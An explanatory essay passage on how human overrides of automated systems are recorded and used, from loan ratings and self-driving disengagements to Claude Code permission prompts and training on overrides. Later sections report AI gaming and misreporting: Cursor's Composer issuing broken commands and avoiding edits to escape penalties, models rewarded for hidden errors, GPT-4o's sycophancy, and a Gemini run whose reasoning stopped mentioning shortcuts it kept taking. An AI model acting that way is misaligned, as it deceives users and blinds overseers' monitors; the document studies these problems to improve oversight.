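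Banks can usually learn more from outcomes than bail courts can. When a bank makes a loan, it sees whether the borrower defaults, regardless of whether it accepted or overrode the rating. But it does not learn whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. An override can also affect the outcome, for instance if a lower grade leads the bank to charge more interest, which makes the loan harder to repay.

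The European Banking Authority's guidelines, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017), distinguish between overriding a model's inputs and overriding its output. An officer who corrects an outdated sales figure overrides an input, while one who accepts all the figures but lowers the grade because the company's only factory has burned down overrides the output. Recording which one the officer overrode shows part of the reason, even if the form has no box for reasons. Repeated corrections to the same input would point to a fault in the data, like the one that gave Allegheny County's call workers the wrong risk scores.

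Old records become harder to use when the model changes. Under the guidelines, banks should take overrides into account when they set the default rate for each grade. But according to a question sent to the EBA, a bank with a new model doesn't have data on how staff would have overridden it in the past. A record should therefore include the model version and the override policy in force at the time.

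### Can oversight make a bad system look safe?

Many laws let governments use algorithms only if a person can overrule them. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and related documents that take this approach. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

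Green argues that most research shows people can't do what these policies expect. They follow wrong advice, reject good advice and give too much weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises. Explanations of the algorithm's output don't reliably help, and can make people trust it even when it is wrong.

Green also argues that ineffective oversight can be worse than useless, because it makes a faulty system seem acceptable. Officials can praise the algorithm when things go well and blame the person using it when they don't. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the system's vendors more responsible than the officers, because they decided to put the system into use.

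Some official guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that human involvement isn't meaningful. Green argues that an algorithm which needs many overrides should be improved or withdrawn. The guidance also creates a bad incentive, since an agency could raise its override rate by having staff reject recommendations at random. Random rejections would not improve discrimination, the difference between how often people reject wrong advice and how often they reject right advice.

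Green would instead require the agency to justify its decision to use the algorithm. The agency would have to publish evidence that the algorithm improves decisions and that the planned oversight works, and it couldn't start using the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. As with a permit to bypass an interlock, the justification is written before the risk is taken, and its readers can refuse. The requirement could also produce boilerplate, because an agency that has already chosen a system has a strong motive to write whatever will get it approved.

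The main reply to Green is that oversight sometimes works. Green acknowledges that Allegheny's staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Angelova and colleagues' later study of bail judges gives some support to both sides, since most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it but a few did better.

A second reply is that imperfect oversight may be better than the alternative. In Skitka's flight experiment, students with a fallible computer aid did slightly better overall than students without one. An agency deciding whether to use an algorithm should likewise compare how well its staff do with it and without it.

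Green's rule about frequent overrides also fits some systems better than others. A warning that is usually wrong can be worth having if people can dismiss it quickly and it occasionally prevents a disaster. A false alarm is much more serious when an algorithm recommends jail, so a high rate of necessary overrides is a stronger argument for withdrawing that algorithm.

These replies depend on evidence that an override log alone can't provide. Green lists written justifications and supervisor approval for overrides among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate.

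### Why a test driver took the wheel

California has published a different kind of override record. Companies testing self-driving cars with a safety driver on its public roads have had to report "disengagements" to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles each year and describe their causes. A disengagement is a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology has failed or because the driver needs to take control immediately for safety.

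Those descriptions could be very short. Waymo, the self-driving car company, used labels such as "unwanted maneuver of the vehicle", "perception discrepancy" and "recklessly behaving road user". The first label means that the car did something wrong, but gives no reason. The last attributes the problem to someone outside the car, although better software might have handled the same situation without a person taking over.

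*Autonomous vehicles' disengagements* (Favarò, Eurich and Nader, 2018) analysed the reports from 2014 to 2017, described the data as fragmented and found several shortcomings in the state's rules. Companies had to decide when safety required a takeover, so two companies could report the same event differently. Their cars also drove on different roads, so a company that tested on quiet highways could report fewer disengagements per mile than one that tested in central San Francisco, even if its software was worse.

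A low disengagement rate also gives companies good publicity, so they have a reason to define disengagements narrowly and to encourage test drivers to wait before taking over. A driver who takes over early may prevent a crash but make the company's figures look worse. Publishing the figures could therefore discourage the overrides that safety drivers are there to make.

Software can help find out what would have happened without an override, which doctors and judges can't do. In its first report, Google counted 69 cases in which drivers had taken control of its self-driving cars for safety. It replayed them in a simulator and found that the car would have hit something in 13. The other 56 takeovers may still have been justified, since a driver shouldn't wait until a crash is certain. The result also depends on how well the simulator predicts what other road users will do, and Google, which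 built the simulator, has an interest in the result.

In April 2025, the department proposed replacing the annual disengagement reports with other data, including reports of system failures. Failure counts would depend less on when a driver chose to take over, though companies would still have to decide what counts as a failure.

### How often people overrule AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as running programs or editing files, as well as answer questions. The best public data on how people supervise agents comes from Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. Its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before each action by default. Users could reject the action, interrupt the agent while it worked or change the settings so that it stopped asking.

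The table combines figures from two 2026 Anthropic publications, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February) and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August).

| What users did | Share |
|---|---|
| Approved a request for permission | 97% of requests |
| Rejected a plan that the agent proposed | 39% of plans |
| Let the agent run with no approvals, as new users | About 20% of sessions |
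| Let the agent run with no approvals, after 750 sessions | Over 40% of sessions |
| Interrupted the agent, as new users | 5% of turns |
| Interrupted the agent, as experienced users | About 9% of turns |

Experienced users interrupt AI agents more often per turn, the stretch of work between an agent starting and stopping. Anthropic thinks that users change how they supervise as they gain experience, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of checking each step. That is plausible, but the higher interruption rate doesn't prove that experienced users watch more closely. Users who approve every action have less need to interrupt because they can stop a bad one at the prompt. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

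Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In 7% of cases users had received enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their minds. At least 19% of interruptions therefore weren't complaints about the agent's work. These reasons are Claude's interpretations rather than ones that users gave, and Anthropic's staff couldn't check the underlying conversations by hand because of privacy rules.

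The 97% approval rate leaves out actions that users never saw. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off. Among active command-line users, 43% had given standing permission to run programs in languages such as Python, which lets an agent do almost anything.

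These settings resemble factory bypasses, except that the software allows them. If the most impatient users stop seeing prompts, the approval rate covers only those who still see them. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* gives an earlier approval rate of 93%. The rise to 97% doesn't show that users became less careful, because the users, the agent and the mix of prompts may all have changed.

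Some people review an agent's work after it has finished. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 pull requests, or proposed changes to shared code, that agents made and projects accepted in May and June 2026. GitHub, the site hosting the code, showed no human reviewer for 44.3% of them. The sample is small, and a missing reviewer doesn't prove that nobody read the change, because the person who asked for it may have read it before submitting it.

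### A reliable agent or an inattentive user?

A user who approves 97% of requests may be reading every one and finding that the agent is nearly always right, or may be clicking "yes" out of habit. The approval rate doesn't show which, because it depends on both the agent's reliability and the user's attention.

Oversight also requires measuring how often people reject actions known to be dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a general coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect.

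143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. An automated classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers rejected six that it had allowed. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is strong evidence that people can approve prompts without reading them properly. Real users may do better, because the testers worked in an environment made for the study and had no files of their own to lose. The decline over a session fits with clicking becoming a habit. Some of the decline could also come from differences between testers, if those who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked through fastest.

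The experiment also helps to interpret the 3% of requests that ordinary users reject. If users caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and rejected nothing else, dangerous commands would have to make up 22% of all requests to produce a 3% rejection rate. Anthropic thinks most requests are safe and routine, so users probably reject many of these requests for other reasons, such as preferring a different method. A short reason for each rejection, even a choice between "unsafe" and "not what I wanted", would help to separate the two kinds of rejection.

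The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users don't approve everything automatically. But they may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the rate isn't evidence that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

Anthropic didn't report how often the testers rejected safe commands, so we can't calculate their discrimination between safe and dangerous ones. It was about 0.11 if they rejected 3% of safe commands, but zero if they rejected 13.6%, in which case the 143 correct rejections were no better than chance. A full test would record responses to both safe and dangerous prompts.

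An organisation could run such tests during ordinary work, as long as approving a planted command has no effect. Testing each person once reveals little, since most of the testers missed theirs. But someone who normally catches half of all dangerous commands would miss ten in a row only about one time in 1,000. Users who know about the tests may read more carefully, which would be a benefit. Anyone who mistakes a real danger for a test will still reject it.

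Response times are easier to collect. A user who approves a long command half a second after it appears can't have read it. A slow response is harder to interpret, because the user may have been thinking about the command or doing something else.

Anthropic responded by asking people less often. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans have used auto mode unless the user chose otherwise. In auto mode, a classifier allows actions it rates as safe and blocks the rest. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. The software returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

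Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behaviour. But Willison points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that it resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

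Auto mode also changes what an approval means. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. The remaining prompts will include more actions that the classifier has already blocked. A user who approves one of these is overriding a warning, like a doctor who continues with a drug order despite an alert. Since these cases are rarer and riskier than the old prompts, asking for a reason would take less time overall and produce more useful answers.

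### The minimum useful record

To learn from overrides, an organisation needs to record six things. The table uses the example of a loan officer who overrules a model.

| What to record | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| What the system recommended | "Decline", from version 4 of the model | Later versions may give different advice |
| What the person saw, and when | A risk score and two risk factors, at 10:02 | The person can't respond to information that wasn't on the screen |
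| What the person did | Approved the loan at 10:09 | A click on "accept" may not match the final decision |
| The reason | "Signed a new supply contract last week" | Someone can check the fact and look for a gap in the data |
| What happened later | The borrower repaid on time | A convincing reason can accompany a bad decision |
| A sample of acceptances | One in 20 cases where the officer followed the model | Overrides alone can't show how often people follow wrong advice |

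It is easy to overlook the need to record the score that a person saw when making a decision. Researchers could study Allegheny's faulty scores because they knew both the score workers had seen and the score the software should have shown. If a system replaces an old score whenever new data arrives, a later reviewer may think that someone ignored a warning that hadn't yet appeared.

Where possible, the record of the action should come from the decision itself rather than from clicks, which can be misleading, as they were in Seoul. For example, a user of a coding agent might reject a command at the prompt and then run it by hand.

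The reason given for an override can be short, and not every override has to require one. Its main purpose is to give a reviewer something to check. The organisation should add the outcome later, from a separate source, so that the person who made the decision doesn't also grade it. The organisation also needs to keep the record long enough for the outcome to appear.

The number of approvals that reviewers need to check depends on how common mistakes are. If 1% of the actions that users approve are dangerous, a random sample of 300 approved actions has a 95% chance of including at least one dangerous action. If only one in 1,000 is dangerous, the chance falls to 26%. To find mistakes that rare, reviewers would do better to look first at actions that could do the most damage, such as deleting a database or publishing private files, and keep a smaller random sample to catch dangers they hadn't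 thought of.

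## Training AI systems on human overrides

An organisation can use its override records to train the next version of its system as well as to check the current one. When a hospital team fixes an alert, it reads the comments and decides what to change. But training adjusts a model automatically from thousands or millions of examples, so the model also learns from the careless ones unless someone filters them out.

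Suppose a coding agent proposes to delete a folder of old invoices. The user rejects the command, moves the folder to a backup drive and types "The auditors need these until March". The rejection can serve as a negative label, which makes the model less likely to propose the same command in a similar situation. The user's command to move the folder is a demonstration for the model to copy. The typed reason adds supervision by narrowing down what the rejection meant. Without it, the model could learn never to delete invoices, never to delete any folder, or always to make a backup first. A reason such as "not now" would not rule out any of these.

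### Learning from someone who takes over

Roboticists face the same problem when a person supervises a robot and takes over when it makes a mistake. In DAgger, a method from 2011, an expert labels each situation the robot got into with the action it should have taken. HG-DAgger, from 2019, lets a person take control at any time and trains the robot to copy what the person does. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) points out that HG-DAgger ignores the timing of the takeover, so the robot may learn to correct its mistakes instead of avoiding them.

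A system can also learn from the moments when nobody takes over. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) describes a system that stores a record every fifth of a second. It stores moments with and without an intervention separately and samples from both, which keeps the few interventions from being underrepresented when uneventful stretches are long.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, go further and model why the person did or didn't take over. They trained a robot arm to fit an eight-sided block through the matching hole in a box:

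1. The researchers gave the arm an initial policy, a rule for choosing actions, which it had learned from 120 recordings. It couldn't complete the task.
2. A person watched the arm work and could take over at any moment with a game controller, then hand back control.
3. At every step, the system recorded the situation, the robot's action, and the person's action or a blank.
4. One neural network estimated what the person would do in each situation. A second estimated what the person expected the robot to do, because people have to decide whether to take over before they see the robot's next move.
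5. The system used both estimates to calculate how likely the person was to take over at each step. Training then adjusted the networks to fit what the person had actually done.
6. The first network became the arm's new policy, and the cycle started again.

For a particular action that the person has in mind, the calculation in step 5 is:

P(take over) = Φ(H − R − c)

H is the value of the person's action, R is the value of what they expect the robot to do, and c is the effort of taking over. The function Φ turns the result into a probability, so that 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 98% and −2 gives 2%.

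Korkmaz and Bıyık use the example of a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. People are more likely to take over if the jar is glass than if it is plastic. Suppose taking over would improve the outcome by 4 for the glass jar and by 1 for the plastic one.

| | Easy controls (c = 2) | Awkward controls (c = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of taking over, glass jar | 98% | 50% |
| Chance of taking over, plastic jar | 16% | 0.1% |

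Now suppose the person does nothing, and the system can't tell which jar the robot was heading for. If both jars were equally likely at first, the chance that it was the glass one is about 3% with easy controls, but 33% with awkward ones. The harder it is to step in, the less a person's inaction shows that the robot was doing well.

A justification requirement also raises c, so a developer who treats each acceptance as approval will train on more wrong labels. The formula can account for this only if c is roughly accurate, and Korkmaz and Bıyık set c by hand for each task.

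When the person doesn't take over, training lowers the predicted chance of a takeover. It can do this by moving the estimate of what the person would do closer to what the person expected from the robot. Training therefore treats the lack of a takeover as a sign that the robot's behaviour was good enough, though not necessarily the best available.

After four rounds of three recordings each, the arm succeeded 80% of the time, while competing methods improved little. The method also did well in simulations, but it probably had an advantage there because the simulated supervisors took over according to the method's own formula. In a study with ten people, the formula predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network did.

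The method considers only the present moment, but a person may wait to see whether the robot recovers. It also assumes that people know what the robot is about to do. Someone with automation bias, who trusts the robot too much, will fail to step in, and the system will record this as approval.

### When avoiding correction becomes the goal

A simpler approach is to give the robot a reward of −1 whenever a person stops it and 0 otherwise. In one simulation by Pronovost and colleagues, a supervisor stopped a lunar lander if it descended too fast near the ground. But a program that learned only to avoid being stopped kept away from the ground, so it never landed.

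The robot can learn more from a supervisor's interventions when they rule out more behavior. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, the robot can avoid being stopped only by doing the task well. But if the supervisor stops only one dangerous move, many policies that are useless for the task will also avoid intervention.

Pronovost and colleagues' solution is to penalise the program for straying from its earlier policy as well as for being stopped. The earlier policy was poor but contained some information about how to land, and with this penalty the lander learned to do so. When the researchers used an earlier policy that contained no information beyond the interventions, the method barely helped. All their supervisors were simulated, so the study doesn't show how well the method works with people.

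Real people's corrections can also be wrong. *Q-OIL* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight people supervised a simulated robot and tended to step in when it stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Training the robot to copy every correction would therefore often teach it actions no better than its own. Even in those cases, the person may have been right that the robot needed help.

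Developers can give doubtful corrections less weight. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) describes earlier work that does this when the robot's current model of the task can't explain the correction. This helps if the person pushed the robot by accident, but it could also discount a correction about something missing from that model.

### Training on accepted and rejected code

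The code editor Cursor uses its customers' decisions as training data. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next change and may suggest it, and the programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

They explain the training with a simplified reward. The model gets 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

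0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore earns the most reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and whether it leads to more suggestions.

During training, the model tries different actions, and the software makes the ones that earn high rewards more likely. The method works properly only with data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to keep releasing new versions to its users. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

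The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the improvement came mainly from showing fewer unwanted suggestions. That makes the tool less distracting, but it doesn't show that the accepted code was any better.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, say the company can release a new version every five hours. They also describe two ways in which Composer learned to avoid bad labels:

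- The training system discarded any example with an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting them as failures.
- Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Like the lander that never landed, it avoided correction by not doing the task. The team noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

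Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulated test, because people who are trying to get work done are less forgiving. This is true only of failures that users notice, since they can't object to the others.

### How acceptance can reward hidden errors

Suppose two versions of a coding model each produce 1,000 changes. Users read 500 of each version's changes and accept the rest unread. They are tired when they read 250 of the 500, and accept all of those. In the other 250, they notice 80% of obvious errors, such as code that won't run, and 20% of hidden ones, such as a rounding mistake that loses a few cents. They reject the changes where they notice an error and accept the rest.

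| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 80 | 20 |
| Hidden errors | 20 | 100 |
| Total errors | 100 | 120 |
| Obvious errors that users reject | 16 | 4 |
| Hidden errors that users reject | 1 | 5 |
| Acceptance rate | 98.3% | 99.1% |

Version B makes more errors but has a higher acceptance rate, so training on acceptance would favour it. People reject obvious errors 20% of the time and hidden ones only 5% of the time, so the model gains reward by replacing obvious errors with hidden ones. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the model has no aim of deceiving people.

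Collecting more data of the same kind would only make the preference for version B more certain, because the mistake is in the labels. Of version B's 991 accepted changes, 111 contain errors. In Anthropic's test, most professional testers approved a dangerous command, and a model trained on those approvals would learn that such commands are acceptable.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

Users can also rate a faulty response highly because they like it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one of several changes in the update was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

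OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks user ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI gives no separate figures for each change, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. A thumbs-down also differs somewhat from an override, since the user is rating an answer rather than refusing an action.

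The update had done well in a trial with a small number of users. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by the same thumbs ratings, so the trial could easily miss a fault that the ratings rewarded. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Like the doctor's hard-to-describe knowledge of a patient, their concern was difficult to justify when the trial results were good, and OpenAI released the update anyway.

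OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. It later said the release had been the wrong decision. The company added tests for sycophancy to its review process and promised to block releases over concerns like those of the testers, even when the measurements look good.

### When training penalises the reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can read this reasoning to look for shortcuts, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. If training rewards or penalises the reasoning itself, it may stop being a reliable guide to what the model does.

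Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

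If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the problem got worse.

In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording, though it doesn't explain why shortcuts became more common. Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

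People's stated reasons can change in a similar way when it is easier to change the explanation than the decision. A pilot who deliberately declined an advisory may find it safer to say "I was slow to react". A doctor facing the nearly hard stop on warfarin could get past it by naming the one infection the software accepted.

But the comparison has limits. A pilot may knowingly choose a misleading explanation, whereas Google's figures don't show that the model intended to hide anything. Training may just have made certain words less likely. Doctors have also usually decided before they type a reason. A model can use its written reasoning to work out the answer, so penalising that reasoning may change the answer as well as the explanation. Finally, Google could compare two similar training runs, with and without the penalty, but a hospital can't see how the same doctor would have behaved without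 it.

Rewarding good reasons carries a similar risk. If training rewards a model more for explanations that reviewers find convincing, the model may learn to write convincing explanations for bad answers.

### Correcting the training signal

Developers can audit a random sample of outputs, including accepted ones, with more time and better tools than ordinary users have. In the example of the two coding models, an audit that caught every error in 300 changes from each version would find about 6 hidden errors from version A and 30 from version B. The totals would be about 30 and 36 errors, too close to show reliably which version is worse, so auditors should record what kind of error they find. Auditors will also miss some hidden errors, but developers can measure how many by planting known errors in the sample.

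Developers can also weight each reviewed output by the inverse of its chance of review. Suppose users read half of the changes to payment code but only one in 20 of the changes to everything else. Of 1,000 changes, 200 affect payments. Users read 100 of those and find 20 errors, and they read 40 of the other 800 and find 2. The error rate among the changes they read is 22 in 140, or 16%. But each payment change they read represents 2 changes, and each other change they read represents 20. Applying these weights gives an estimate of 80 errors in 1,000, or 8%.

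The estimate is fragile, because one more error among the 40 lightly reviewed changes would raise it to 10%. Weighting also does not correct for errors that readers miss or types of change that nobody reads. Developers have to know the chance that a change is reviewed, which is easiest if the software selects changes for review at random. They should treat a change that the user accepted unread as unlabelled, not as a success.

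Later outcomes can reveal errors that the user missed at first. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that tuning its coding assistant Copilot for acceptance could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how much of the accepted text programmers keep, and a new model increased this by 20%. In a trial of Composer, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

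A hidden error stays in the code until someone finds it. A bug report is better evidence, but it may come months later, after Cursor has replaced the model hundreds of times. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on data from older versions is harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Outcomes that arrive this late may therefore be more useful for testing new versions than for training them.

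Developers can avoid training on the stated reasons they use for monitoring. They can still read a model's reasoning to find a faulty task or reward, then fix that rather than penalise the reasoning. But if they discard every version of the model whose reasoning looks suspicious, they are selecting for reasoning that looks clean, though less strongly than training would.

Users' override reasons also need some protection from use in training, because they reveal what reviewers look for. If users often reject changes with the reason "touches the payment system", a model trained on those reasons may learn to leave payment code alone, or it may keep changing that code and learn to describe the changes differently. Developers could keep a random share of the reasons out of training and have auditors check the code itself for the problems those reasons describe.
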